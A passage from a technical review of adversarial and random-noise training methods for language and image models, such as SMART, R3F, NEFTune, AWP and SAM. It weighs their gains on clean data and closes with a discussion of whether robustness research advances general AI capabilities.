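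RTE is also one of the SuperGLUE tasks. A gain of 2.6 points on it would add about 0.3 to the SuperGLUE average, three times the single model's lead over the human baseline. SiFT could therefore have put the model ahead of that baseline. But the gain comes from seven more correct answers on the development set, and it may not carry over to the hidden test set, where the model with SiFT scored 93.2% on RTE.

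## Whether random noise does as well

VAT, FreeLB and SMART use extra computation to search for a harmful perturbation. If random noise improved clean accuracy just as much, the search would be wasted, and the gains would be poor evidence for worst-case training. The search clearly helped in VAT's image experiments, but in the best-known comparison for language-model fine-tuning, random noise worked about as well.

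### R3F: SMART's penalty without the search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, introduced R3F. It keeps SMART's smoothness penalty but perturbs the embeddings *x* with random noise *z*:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \, \text{KL}_S\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+z)\right), \qquad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I) \;\text{ or }\; U(-\sigma, \sigma)$$

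KL_S is the symmetrized KL divergence, and σ was 10⁻⁵, the same as SMART's budget for each coordinate. R3F also drops SMART's proximal term, so the two methods differ in more than the search. A variant called R4F also rescales the weights of the final classification layers so that they can't magnify changes in the vectors they receive.

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured computation in forward passes and counted a backward pass as two. By their count, an update takes 3 units in ordinary training, 4 in R3F, and 6 in SMART or FreeLB with one attack step. The figure for R3F looks too low because R3F's loss depends on the predictions for both the clean and the noisy text. The backward pass therefore has to cover both copies, which would bring the total to 6. Counted this way, FreeLB still takes 6 units but SMART takes 9, which fits Jiang and colleagues' estimate that SMART triples training time.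 R3F probably takes less computation than SMART but no less than FreeLB.

The GLUE experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ten random seeds per task. They included two versions of ordinary fine-tuning: the usual recipe, and an improved one that trained for longer and corrected a flaw in the optimizer. The median scores on the development sets were:

| Task | Usual recipe | Improved recipe | R3F |
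|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| MRPC | 84.4 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 66.2 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.2 |

R3F did about as well as SMART where both have medians, scoring 91.1 against 90.85 on MNLI and 96.2 against 96.6 on SST-2. On CoLA, the best of R3F's ten runs scored 71.2, close to the published scores of 71.1 for FreeLB and 70.6 for SMART. But on RTE, R3F's best score was 88.5, well below the 92.0 that Jiang and colleagues reported for SMART, though the small development set makes any RTE comparison unreliable.

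### Better baselines

The improved recipe alone accounts for about two-thirds of R3F's gain on MNLI and MRPC, half on CoLA and a little under half on RTE. On SST-2, the improved recipe beat R3F. The gaps between the best runs were even smaller on two tasks, with R3F ahead by 91.6 to 91.1 on MRPC and by 97.0 to 96.9 on SST-2. R3F led by 1.8 points on CoLA.

Both improvements came from *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), which studied why fine-tuning on small datasets is so unstable. The optimizer flaw concerns Adam, which divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam normally corrects for this, but BERT's original code left the correction out. With the usual settings and a constant gradient, the uncorrected step at update *t* is too large by a factor of

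$$\frac{1-0.9^t}{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}$$

This factor is 3.2 at the first update, peaks at about 6.6 around the twelfth, and is still 1.6 after 470 updates, about the length of a SMART run on RTE. Starting with a low learning rate offsets some of this, but a short run on a small dataset may never reach the intended step size.

So some of the benefit credited to perturbations may come from making up for a bad training recipe. Hua and colleagues' 25-seed test of SMART, for example, used Adam without the correction. But better baselines don't explain all of the benefit, since FreeLB's median of 71.1 on CoLA is still well above the improved recipe's 68.4.

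### Two independent tests of R3F

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, tested R3F against their own method. They used BERT-large and the corrected optimizer, cut the training sets for MNLI, QQP and QNLI to 10,000 examples, and averaged five successful runs. R3F did no better than corrected fine-tuning on five of seven GLUE tasks. It averaged 77.3, compared with 77.0 for corrected fine-tuning.

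They also tried adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings without R3F's penalty on changed predictions. The noise alone beat R3F on six of the seven tasks and averaged 78.4. They used one learning rate for every method, which may have suited some better than others. They left out SMART and FreeLB because R3F had reportedly beaten both, so the results don't show whether a search would have helped.

The same experiments cast doubt on R3F's proposed mechanism. Aghajanyan and colleagues argued that fine-tuning destroys generally useful information in a pretrained model, an effect they called *representational collapse*, and that R3F prevents it. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on one task, froze it, and trained a new final layer for each of several other tasks. R3F and R4F did best. When Razdaibiedina and colleagues repeated the test with eight different starting tasks, R3F averaged 38.5,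 slightly below the 39.4 for corrected fine-tuning.

R3F did better in *HyPe* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2022). On four small GLUE tasks with BERT-large, it averaged 80.5, compared with 79.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. HyPe adds random noise to the input of every layer instead of only to the embeddings, and has no penalty term. It averaged 80.8. With three seeds per task, the difference between HyPe and R3F is far too small to show that either is better.

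HyPe's gain is hard to attribute to the noise. The score of 80.8 uses the best noise size for each task, while using one size for every task gives between 80.0 and 80.5. Those sizes range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and a thousandfold increase should make a smoothing effect about a million times stronger, yet the scores barely changed. Yuan and colleagues also turned off dropout when they used HyPe. With dropout on, HyPe averaged 79.9, which halves the gain. Their comparison doesn't include a model with neither dropout nor noise, so turning off dropout may have produced some of the improvement.

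The benefit of HyPe also shrank with more data. It raised RoBERTa-large's average score by more than seven points with 1,000 training examples per task, but by only about 0.2 points on four larger tasks. Much of the larger gain may have come from avoiding failed runs, since ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was very unstable, with standard deviations of about 12 points on CoLA and MNLI.

### NEFTune

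Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, applied random noise to *instruction tuning*, which fine-tunes a language model to answer requests. NEFTune has no penalty term. It trains on the ordinary loss with noisy embeddings:

$$X' = X + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\varepsilon$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens, *d* is the number of values in each embedding, and each entry of ε is a random number between −1 and 1. The scaling rule, which comes from FreeLB and FLAG, keeps the total length of the noise at about α/√3 (2.9 when α is 5) however long the text is. In a 100-token text with 4,096 values per embedding, each value then moves by up to 0.008, about 800 times R3F's σ.

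The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of answers it prefers. The results for LLaMA-2-7B were:

| Training data | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, NEFTune | Average answer, ordinary (characters) | Average answer, NEFTune (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79 | 64.69 | 375 | 1,062 |
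| Evol-Instruct | 70.34 | 79.60 | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74 | 76.28 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00 | 70.61 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The 35-point jump is an outlier, since the other three gains were between 7 and 10 points. It also depended on the judge. When ChatGPT replaced GPT-4, the win rate for Alpaca rose by only about 14 points, from 48.26 to 62.55. Jain and colleagues chose α from three values using AlpacaEval itself, but all three gave nearly the same results on Alpaca, so this choice can't explain much of the gain.

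Gains were usually smaller with QLoRA, which compresses the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters. On Alpaca, with ChatGPT as judge, the best NEFTune setting raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 26.71 to 31.43 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 31.99 to 42.17. With full fine-tuning, scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so NEFTune seems to have changed how the models answered more than what they knew.

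### Better answers or longer ones?

AlpacaEval's judges tend to prefer longer answers, and NEFTune nearly tripled the length of the Alpaca model's. Jain and colleagues checked this by making an ordinary LLaMA-1 model write more:

| Model | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.36 | 375 |
| Forced to continue | 38.58 | 1,111 |
| Asked for a long, comprehensive answer | 48.01 | 621 |
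| NEFTune | 61.99 | 1,058 |

The NEFTune paper concluded that longer answers alone couldn't explain the gain. That is probably right, but the check is weaker than it looks. One part of it forced the model to continue after it would normally stop, which is likely to produce padding. The other part asked the model for a fuller answer. This gave more than half of NEFTune's improvement, even though the answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's.

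The researchers also compared the two models' answers themselves, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred NEFTune's in 88 of 140 cases and called 22 draws, so NEFTune won 74.6% of the decided cases. When GPT-4 compared the same two models, NEFTune scored 92.8%. The researchers' preference for NEFTune was apparently weaker than GPT-4's, and their comparison didn't control for length either.

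A better check starts with a model that already writes long answers. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 long, edited Alpaca examples with and without NEFTune. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has a much stronger comparison model, GPT-4 Turbo:

| Model | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, NEFTune | Average length, ordinary | Average length, NEFTune |
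|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.00 | 7.88 | 1,732 | 1,801 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.74 | 11.94 | 1,170 | 1,199 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.44 | 8.76 | 1,646 | 1,582 |

With answers nearly equal in length, the gain on Llama-2-7B amounts to about 15 of the 805 instructions, and the gains on the other two models to two or three each. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, NEFTune raised two of the models' scores by 0.10 and 0.18 and lowered the third by 0.11. These results don't prove that length caused the original gains, because the training data had changed too. Zhao and colleagues suggested that good data matters more than noise, which would also explain why NEFTune helped most on the original Alpaca data.

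AlpacaEval 2.0 can also adjust win rates for length with a statistical model, but the adjustment isn't fully reliable. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the comparison model's, nobody can estimate how good its shorter answers would be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Tasks with definite correct answers avoid this problem.

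Later versions of NEFTune haven't settled whether the noise itself helps. *SymNoise* (2023) uses symmetric noise and reports a 69.04% win rate for LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, but it measures this with the original AlpacaEval, which favors longer answers. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to selected layers. Its results on reasoning and knowledge tests depend on the noise level and which layers receive it, and it tests many settings, so some would probably have beaten the baseline by chance.

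### Adversarial and random noise in the same experiments

Jain and colleagues also compared NEFTune with FreeLB, and Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, compared it with several adversarial methods. Cohen and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Their one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method applied to embeddings. The results on unaltered text were:

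| Task | Model | Ordinary | NEFTune | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | LLaMA-1-7B | 62.30 | 67.45 | FreeLB 63.48 |
| BLESS (how two words relate) | DeBERTa-v3 | 89.81 | 89.08 | One-step 89.83 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | DeBERTa-v3 | 55.0 | 55.0 | One-step 57.8 |
| SQuAD | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 58.92 | 59.72 | FreeLB 57.00, SMART 52.64 |
| SQuAD | Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.00 | 58.12 | FreeLB 53.92 |
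| TweetQA (questions about tweets) | LLaMA-2-7B | 68.09 | 69.34 | FreeLB 76.57, SMART 66.71 |
| TweetQA | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 65.5 | 66.9 | SMART 66.6 |

Neither random nor adversarial noise is consistently better. NEFTune, which adds random noise, most clearly beats ordinary training on AlpacaEval, but longer answers could explain that gain. On the other tasks it was never more than 1.4 points better than ordinary training. Adversarial training varied much more, from 8.5 points above ordinary training to 6.3 below. The LLaMA and Qwen models in Cohen and colleagues' tests were trained on only 200 examples, and Qwen's score with ordinary training had a standard deviation of 3 points, so small differences in those tests are weak evidence.

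The random noise was probably much larger than the adversarial change. The one-step attack moved each embedding value by 10⁻⁴, so a 50-token text in a model with 768-number embeddings would move a total distance of 0.02. NEFTune's usual noise has a length of at least 2.9. If Cohen and colleagues kept that setting, their random noise was about 150 times as long as the adversarial change.

They also found that the one-step attack helped more when data was scarce. On Banking77, which sorts customer questions into 77 types, the attack raised the accuracy of BERT-base with LoRA from 91.56% to 91.77% when all the training data was used, and from 36.29% to 43.30% when 5% was used. But with so little data, the baseline got only a few hundred updates, so it may have needed longer training. In a similar test with DeBERTa-v3, adversarial training added 23.6 points with LoRA but only 1.3 with full fine-tuning.

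### Why the search helped VAT but not R3F

VAT's advantage over random noise was largest when labels were scarce. One reason its results differ from R3F's is that VAT could smooth its predictions over tens of thousands of unlabelled images, while R3F applied its penalty only to labelled text. Smoothing in the right direction matters more when the model has to use a few labelled examples to classify a large unlabelled dataset.

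Pretraining is another possible explanation. A pretrained model already has useful features, and SMART's ablation on RTE suggests that almost any restraint on fine-tuning can prevent overfitting. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's text classifier was also pretrained, and adversarial perturbations still helped it far more than random ones.

The size of the perturbation looks more important. A 50-token text in RoBERTa-large has 51,200 embedding values. In a two-class task, only one direction changes the prediction, so nearly all of the length of a random perturbation lies in directions that have no effect. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, a SMART-style step of 10⁻⁵ per value should produce a penalty about 30,000 times larger than R3F's noise does. Aghajanyan and colleagues searched values of λ only up to 5 on GLUE, which is too small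 to make up the difference. If both methods worked as described, they should have behaved very differently.

Dropout may explain why they didn't. R3F runs the clean and noisy text through the model separately, with a dropout rate of 10%. By default, each pass switches off different units, which probably changes the prediction far more than noise of 10⁻⁵ does. The penalty would then mostly train the model to give the same answer whichever units are missing. A method called R-Drop does this deliberately, without added noise, and averaged 80.6 in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, against 80.5 for R3F. SMART may have had the same side effect, and two GitHub users' reports suggest that its released code may also have used nearly random perturbations. R3F's success shows that the search was unnecessary for those gains, but it is weak evidence about whether a properly sized adversarial perturbation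 beats a properly sized random one.

Miyato and colleagues also tuned the size of their random noise over a wide range, while R3F used a single size. The adversarial search also clearly beat random noise in Herrmann and colleagues' pyramid experiments, which trained image models from scratch.

A fair test would use one pretrained model, the corrected optimizer, and the same dropped units for the clean and perturbed passes. It would compare adversarial and random perturbations with the same loss, and tune the size of each separately. The sizes tried for random noise would have to be much larger, because in the RoBERTa example the noise would need to be about 180 times longer than the adversarial perturbation to produce the same penalty. Ordinary training with the same total computation would be a useful control, as would R-Drop, which would measure the effect of dropout alone.

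The test would also need several dataset sizes, with and without unlabelled text, and many more seeds than usual. If the standard deviation of scores across seeds is 2 points, as it is on RTE, each method needs 32 runs to bring the standard error of the difference between two methods' mean scores down to half a point.

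## Which methods entered standard training

Adversarial methods for raising clean accuracy have been used in released models, competition entries and two record-setting language models, but there is little sign of them in the standard recipes for large models. Use in a release or a competition doesn't show that a method became standard, because a company may train one model with it and never use it again, and a competition team will try almost anything to improve its ranking. The best evidence of adoption would be a developer's own account of using the method in a production model.

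### AdvProp: released models, but little retraining

Xie and colleagues released their trained AdvProp networks, and others have continued to convert and run them. Ross Wightman converted them from TensorFlow to PyTorch, another neural network framework, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b4.ap_in1k*. The developers of tfimm then converted Wightman's versions back to TensorFlow. In May 2026, six and a half years after the AdvProp paper, xujiashuai reported running the smallest network on a Huawei chip in *tf_efficientnet_b0_ap on Ascend NPU*.

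The *EfficientNet* page in the documentation for MMClassification, a library of image classifiers, offers AdvProp weights for every size from B0 to B8. It lists gains over AutoAugment alone of 0.2 to 0.4 points for B0 to B5 and 0.7 to 0.8 for B6 and B7, close to those in the original paper. Users could download these weights but not train new networks the same way because, according to the page, the library supports training with AutoAugment but not with AdvProp.

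AdvProp requires extra computation only during training, so people who use an already trained network have no reason to avoid it. Continued downloads are therefore weak evidence that anyone still trains with AdvProp. The EfficientNet developers also had an alternative that needed less computation: they released a B8 trained with RandAugment, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b8.ra_in1k*. A B7 trained with extra unlabelled images soon beat AdvProp's best ImageNet result.

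In 2023, Hugging Face added NEFTune to TRL, a library for fine-tuning language models, where users turn it on with a single setting. NEFTune's noise is random, so this doesn't count as adopting an adversarial method. It does suggest that ease of use matters, since adding noise to the embeddings takes a few lines of code, while AdvProp needs an attack inside the training loop and a second set of normalization layers.

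### Adversarial weight perturbation in competitions

SMART and SiFT both contributed to leading entries on language benchmarks, in 2019 and 2020. In later competitions, the best-documented adversarial method is *adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP), which attacks the model's parameters as well as its inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_j\| \le \gamma \|\theta_j\|} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

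Here θⱼ stands for the weights in layer *j*, vⱼ is the change to them, and γ limits the size of that change to a fraction of the weights' size. If γ is 0.005 and a layer's weights have a norm of 20, the change can have a norm of at most 0.1. As with input perturbations, training uses the changed weights only to compute a gradient, then removes the change and updates the original weights.

Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced AWP in 2020 as a defence method, to narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and the often much lower robust accuracy on test images. Competitors on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, then used it to raise ordinary test scores. *A Journey Through Kaggle Text Data Competitions From 2021 to 2023* (2023) reviews the top three solutions from each of nine contests. At least five of the 27 solutions used AWP, with reported gains of between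 0.001 and about 0.01 on the teams' own validation data. The review doesn't estimate how much scores varied between runs, so the smallest gains may be noise. Winners' write-ups also leave out teams that tried AWP and saw no improvement.

Weights & Biases' *How To Build an Efficient NLP Model* is a first-hand account from a team that came second in the efficiency track of a 2022 Kaggle contest on student essays. A teammate recommended AWP for stabilizing training, and the writer, who had not yet read the theory, got "a huge boost" from an overnight run. That run was also longer than usual and needed its own tuning, so AWP may not account for all of the improvement.

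Competitors were still using AWP in 2025. In *7th Place Solution*, Wu and Takano list it among the key techniques for the neural networks in their entry to the Ariel Data Challenge, a contest to analyse signals from distant planets. They placed seventh of 860 teams, according to *NeurIPS* (2025), a review of the contest by one of the pair. They also used added noise, reversed signals and several other techniques, and did not report how much AWP alone contributed.

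Contest teams' use of AWP is the clearest case of a method from robustness research being used for clean accuracy, but it is a modest one. At least five of 27 solutions used AWP, which makes it a familiar option but not a default. Contest teams also care about gains too small to justify extra training in most other settings.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

*Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) looks very similar to AWP, but it leaves the inputs alone:

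$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \; L(\theta + v)$$

The aim is to find parameters where the loss stays low even after a small change to them. Such a point is a *flat minimum*. At a sharp minimum, the same change raises the loss a lot. Each training step makes two passes:

1. Compute the gradient *g* at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to θ + ρg/‖g‖, and compute a new gradient there.
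3. Return to the original parameters and update them using the new gradient.

Suppose the loss near a minimum rises by half the curvature times the squared distance from it. With ρ = 0.05, the worst-case loss is 0.125 above the minimum if the curvature is 100, and 0.00125 above it if the curvature is 1. The SAM objective would therefore be lower at the flatter minimum even if the ordinary loss there were 0.1 higher.

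SAM, which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, the same year as AWP, came from research on flat minima. It is therefore not an example of adversarial robustness research improving general performance, though it would have been a much bigger one than AWP. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *Flat minima* in 1997, 16 years before the first paper on adversarial examples, and *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) places SAM in this line of work, with AWP as a related technique. The two literatures still ended up close together. AWP's inventors also wanted a flatter loss, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* uses AWP to find flat minima by perturbing only the parameters, which makes its objective almost the same as SAM's.

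SAM may improve a model without lowering its training loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM and with AdamW, the usual optimizer. The SAM models had similar or slightly worse loss on general text, but fine-tuning damaged them less. In one comparison, two 60-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on computer code until both had learned it equally well. Loss on general text rose by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and 0.1 in the SAM model.

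SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end of training. They took a one-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued training it on 50 billion more, with either SAM or AdamW. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version had forgotten 31% less than the AdamW version. Using SAM for just the last 50 billion tokens adds about 1.2% to the total training compute.

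Other changes give some of this benefit with even less compute. In the smaller models, Watts and colleagues also reduced forgetting by raising the peak learning rate or by shortening the final phase in which the learning rate falls, and neither change needs a second pass. The worst-case search may also matter less than the formula suggests. They note that SAM with very small batches is thought to reduce the average curvature over all directions, while SAM on the full dataset reduces the largest curvature. Small random perturbations also penalize the average curvature.

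SAM remains an active research topic. In early 2026, *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* aimed to reduce the computation SAM needs, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* adapted it to training language models on people's preferences between answers.

### Recipes for large language models

Watts and colleagues describe AdamW as the standard pretraining recipe for OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Llama 3, which is evidence that these three model families were not pretrained with SAM. Their developers may still have perturbed embeddings during fine-tuning, because that method works with any optimizer.

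The leading closed models are harder to assess because companies don't publish their full training recipes. A developer may have used adversarial perturbations without mentioning them in its technical report. Good results in papers are equally weak evidence that a developer did use them, since many methods that look good in papers never reach production. DeBERTa is still a good example of a large company's researchers disclosing adversarial fine-tuning in a flagship model, but it dates from 2020, and they described the method, SiFT, as part of a benchmark entry, not a commercial product.

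### Bird sounds: a recent gain on clean data

Adversarial input perturbations can still help when a model's training data differs from the data it is used on. René Heinrich and colleagues tested this on bird recordings in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. The training recordings mostly had one clear bird close to the microphone. The test recordings came from fixed outdoor sensors, where several species often call at once over wind and other noise.

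Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate model for each of seven test sets, using only the species in that set. No test species was new to the model, so the difficulty came from changes in recording conditions and location. They cut the audio into five-second clips and turned each into a spectrogram, an image of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. Both networks had the same main body and about 88 million parameters. ConvNeXt had an ordinary final layer, while AudioProtoPNet compared each clip with learned examples of each species.

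The training method combined a TRADES-style smoothness penalty with AWP. It used a one-step attack on the spectrogram and allowed each layer's weights to change by 0.5% of their length. Heinrich and colleagues tried five input budgets on recordings from an eighth site and chose 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation of the spectrogram values. The scores below measure how well a model ranks clips that contain a species above clips that don't, averaged over all species, with 1 as a perfect score:

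| Test recordings | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Hawaii | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Europe | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| North-eastern US | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
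| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The gains were measured against a strong baseline, whose training already included heavy augmentation with background noise, artificial noise, mixed clips and masked parts of the spectrogram. They were less consistent on a simpler measure, the share of clips where the model's top guess was a species actually present. ConvNeXt's average on that measure rose only from 0.56 to 0.57, and its score on the High Sierra Nevada recordings fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

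Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each test set differed from its training set. Larger differences tended to go with larger gains, but the rank correlation was only 0.43. With seven test sets, the correlation would have to be about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Gains were as large on the north-eastern US recordings as on those from the Amazon, although the US recordings' estimated difference from the training data was much smaller.

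It isn't clear which part of the method helped. On the recordings used to choose the budget, ConvNeXt scored 0.47 with ordinary training, 0.53 with an input budget of 0.001, and 0.56 with a budget of 0.1. Input changes a hundred times smaller therefore gave two-thirds of the gain. One explanation is that AWP produced most of the gain, since it was active in every adversarial run. But a change of 0.001 isn't negligible, because a ten-step attack of that size lowered the ordinary ConvNeXt's score by roughly 16%. Heinrich and colleagues didn't test the input and weight perturbations separately, or replace the attack with random noise of the same size. For each setting, they also reported only the training run with the lowest validation loss out of five, so the variation between runs is unknown.

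Whatever the cause, the networks improved on ordinary inputs without becoming very robust. Ten-step attacks with half the perturbation budget used in training still cut their score by more than four-fifths.

### Why use stayed limited

Researchers have tested the extra computation more directly than most of the possible reasons for not adopting these methods. When Mei and colleagues reduced AdvProp's computation to that of ordinary training, its gain on clean images shrank. A developer with a fixed budget could reasonably spend it on a larger network or more data instead. The extra computation is a weaker objection to fine-tuning methods, because fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, and to methods that developers can leave until the last 1% of training.

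Researchers have also thoroughly compared adversarial training with ordinary augmentation, at least for images. Xie and colleagues found that AutoAugment helped more than AdvProp on EfficientNets up to B4, while AdvProp helped more from B5 upwards. Even in large networks, though, adversarial images usually improve accuracy less when the training recipe has strong augmentation than when it has weak augmentation.

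The size of modern datasets may matter most for language models, though the evidence is only indirect. Image classifiers typically go through their training set dozens of times or more, which gives them many chances to memorize it. Large language models see much of their pretraining text only about once, so a regularizer has less overfitting to prevent. SAM didn't improve pretraining loss, which fits this explanation. ALUM's gain from adversarial pretraining is some evidence against it, although BERT's training data was small by current standards. A direct test would train two models for the same number of steps, one with a single pass over a large dataset and the other with many passes over a small part of it, and measure how much adversarial training helps each.

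A good explanation for why adversarial training did not become standard in language-model fine-tuning is that random noise takes less compute. R3F, which uses such noise, gave practitioners an easier option than SMART, whether or not SMART's search for adversarial perturbations was useful. This explanation doesn't work well for images, where random perturbations did much worse than adversarial ones.

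Changes in how people use language models probably also contributed, though nobody seems to have measured their effect. FreeLB and SMART mostly solved a problem that arises when someone fine-tunes a model on a few thousand labelled examples for one task. A general-purpose model can now do many of those tasks from a written instruction, so there is no fine-tuning to regularize.

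## What these cases show about worst-case research and capabilities

AdvProp, FreeLB and SMART used attacks to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is some evidence against the idea that research on worst-case failures should advance general capabilities less than research that improves average behaviour. The idea is plausible because protecting a model against attack usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. It matters to some AI safety researchers, who want to make models safer without also making them more capable.

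### The case for expecting little spillover

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term *capabilities externality* for a gain in general ability that is a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They don't regard such gains as bad in themselves. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it, so the effect on safety is mixed. They advise safety researchers to improve a safety metric by more than ordinary progress would.

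Suppose ordinary progress raises robust accuracy by one point for every point of clean accuracy. A method that adds ten points to both then leaves the balance between safety and capability unchanged, while one that adds ten points to robust accuracy alone improves it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that Mądry and colleagues' PGD training improves the balance between safety and capabilities, because it makes models more robust while lowering clean accuracy and requiring more computation for training. They acknowledged that adversarial training had improved the overall performance of language models, but called this "a one-off improvement with limited potential for further gains". They didn't mention AdvProp, which was more than two years old by then and used the same attack.

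The loss of accuracy limits spillover into capabilities, but it also limits how many deployed systems adversarial training protects. Hendrycks and Mazeika give it as one reason why most image classifiers in real use are not adversarially trained.

The fifth post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, which Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that a model can become more accurate on familiar kinds of data without becoming much more robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are still highly vulnerable to attack. It suggests that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average-case capabilities. If so, robustness needs research of its own, but that research could still improve capabilities.

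*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual arguments about whether making a model more robust also improves its general capabilities. One side argues that withstanding more poisons doesn't make a person more intelligent, and that withstanding malformed inputs doesn't generally make a program faster or easier to use. The other side argues that a model that resists attack may have better internal representations, which should help it with new inputs of every kind. The paper calls the arguments on both sides dubious and recommends measuring the effect instead.

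*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a research project proposal, makes a similar complaint about AI research in general. Its author knew of no thorough attempt to weigh capabilities impacts against safety impacts, and worried that researchers' attitudes might partly reflect a wish to continue their own work.

### Correlations between robustness and capability

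Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models, and used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

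| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs chosen for difficulty | 97.9% |
| Adversarial NLI | Questions people wrote to fool models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | GLUE questions with altered text | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word-level changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests plus text found using gradients | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
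| PGD on ImageNet | Images attacked with a budget of 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests reworded by another model | −42.8% |

AdvGLUE behaves much like an ordinary benchmark. The unaltered GLUE tasks had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so altering the text did not separate robustness from capability. More capable models tended to do worse against PGD attacks and jailbreaks. The accompanying post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, advises researchers to focus on safety problems that scale doesn't solve, and resisting these attacks seems to be one.

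Tang and colleagues found a similar split when they trained 49 image architectures with the same techniques. Four of the five most accurate architectures on ordinary ImageNet images were also among the top five on ImageNet-A. None of them was among the top five against AutoAttack, where transformers took every place. (The shared recipe suited transformers badly and probably lowered their clean accuracy, so the split may be exaggerated.)

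These figures describe differences between models, so they can't show how robustness research affects capability. If a new defence raised every model's capability score by the same large amount, the models' ranking and every correlation would stay the same.

The PGD figure needs particular care because all 63 models behind it were adversarially trained. If their developers used different perturbation budgets, that alone could produce a negative correlation, because models trained with small budgets would tend to have higher clean accuracy and less resistance to an attack at 8/255.

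### AdvProp under attack

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on corrupted, stylized and naturally difficult images, but didn't report its accuracy under attack. That accuracy is probably low, because AdvProp uses much smaller perturbation budgets than earlier ImageNet defences and discards the auxiliary batch norms after training. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained on both clean and adversarial images lost all its robustness when it used the batch-norm scales and shifts learned from clean images.

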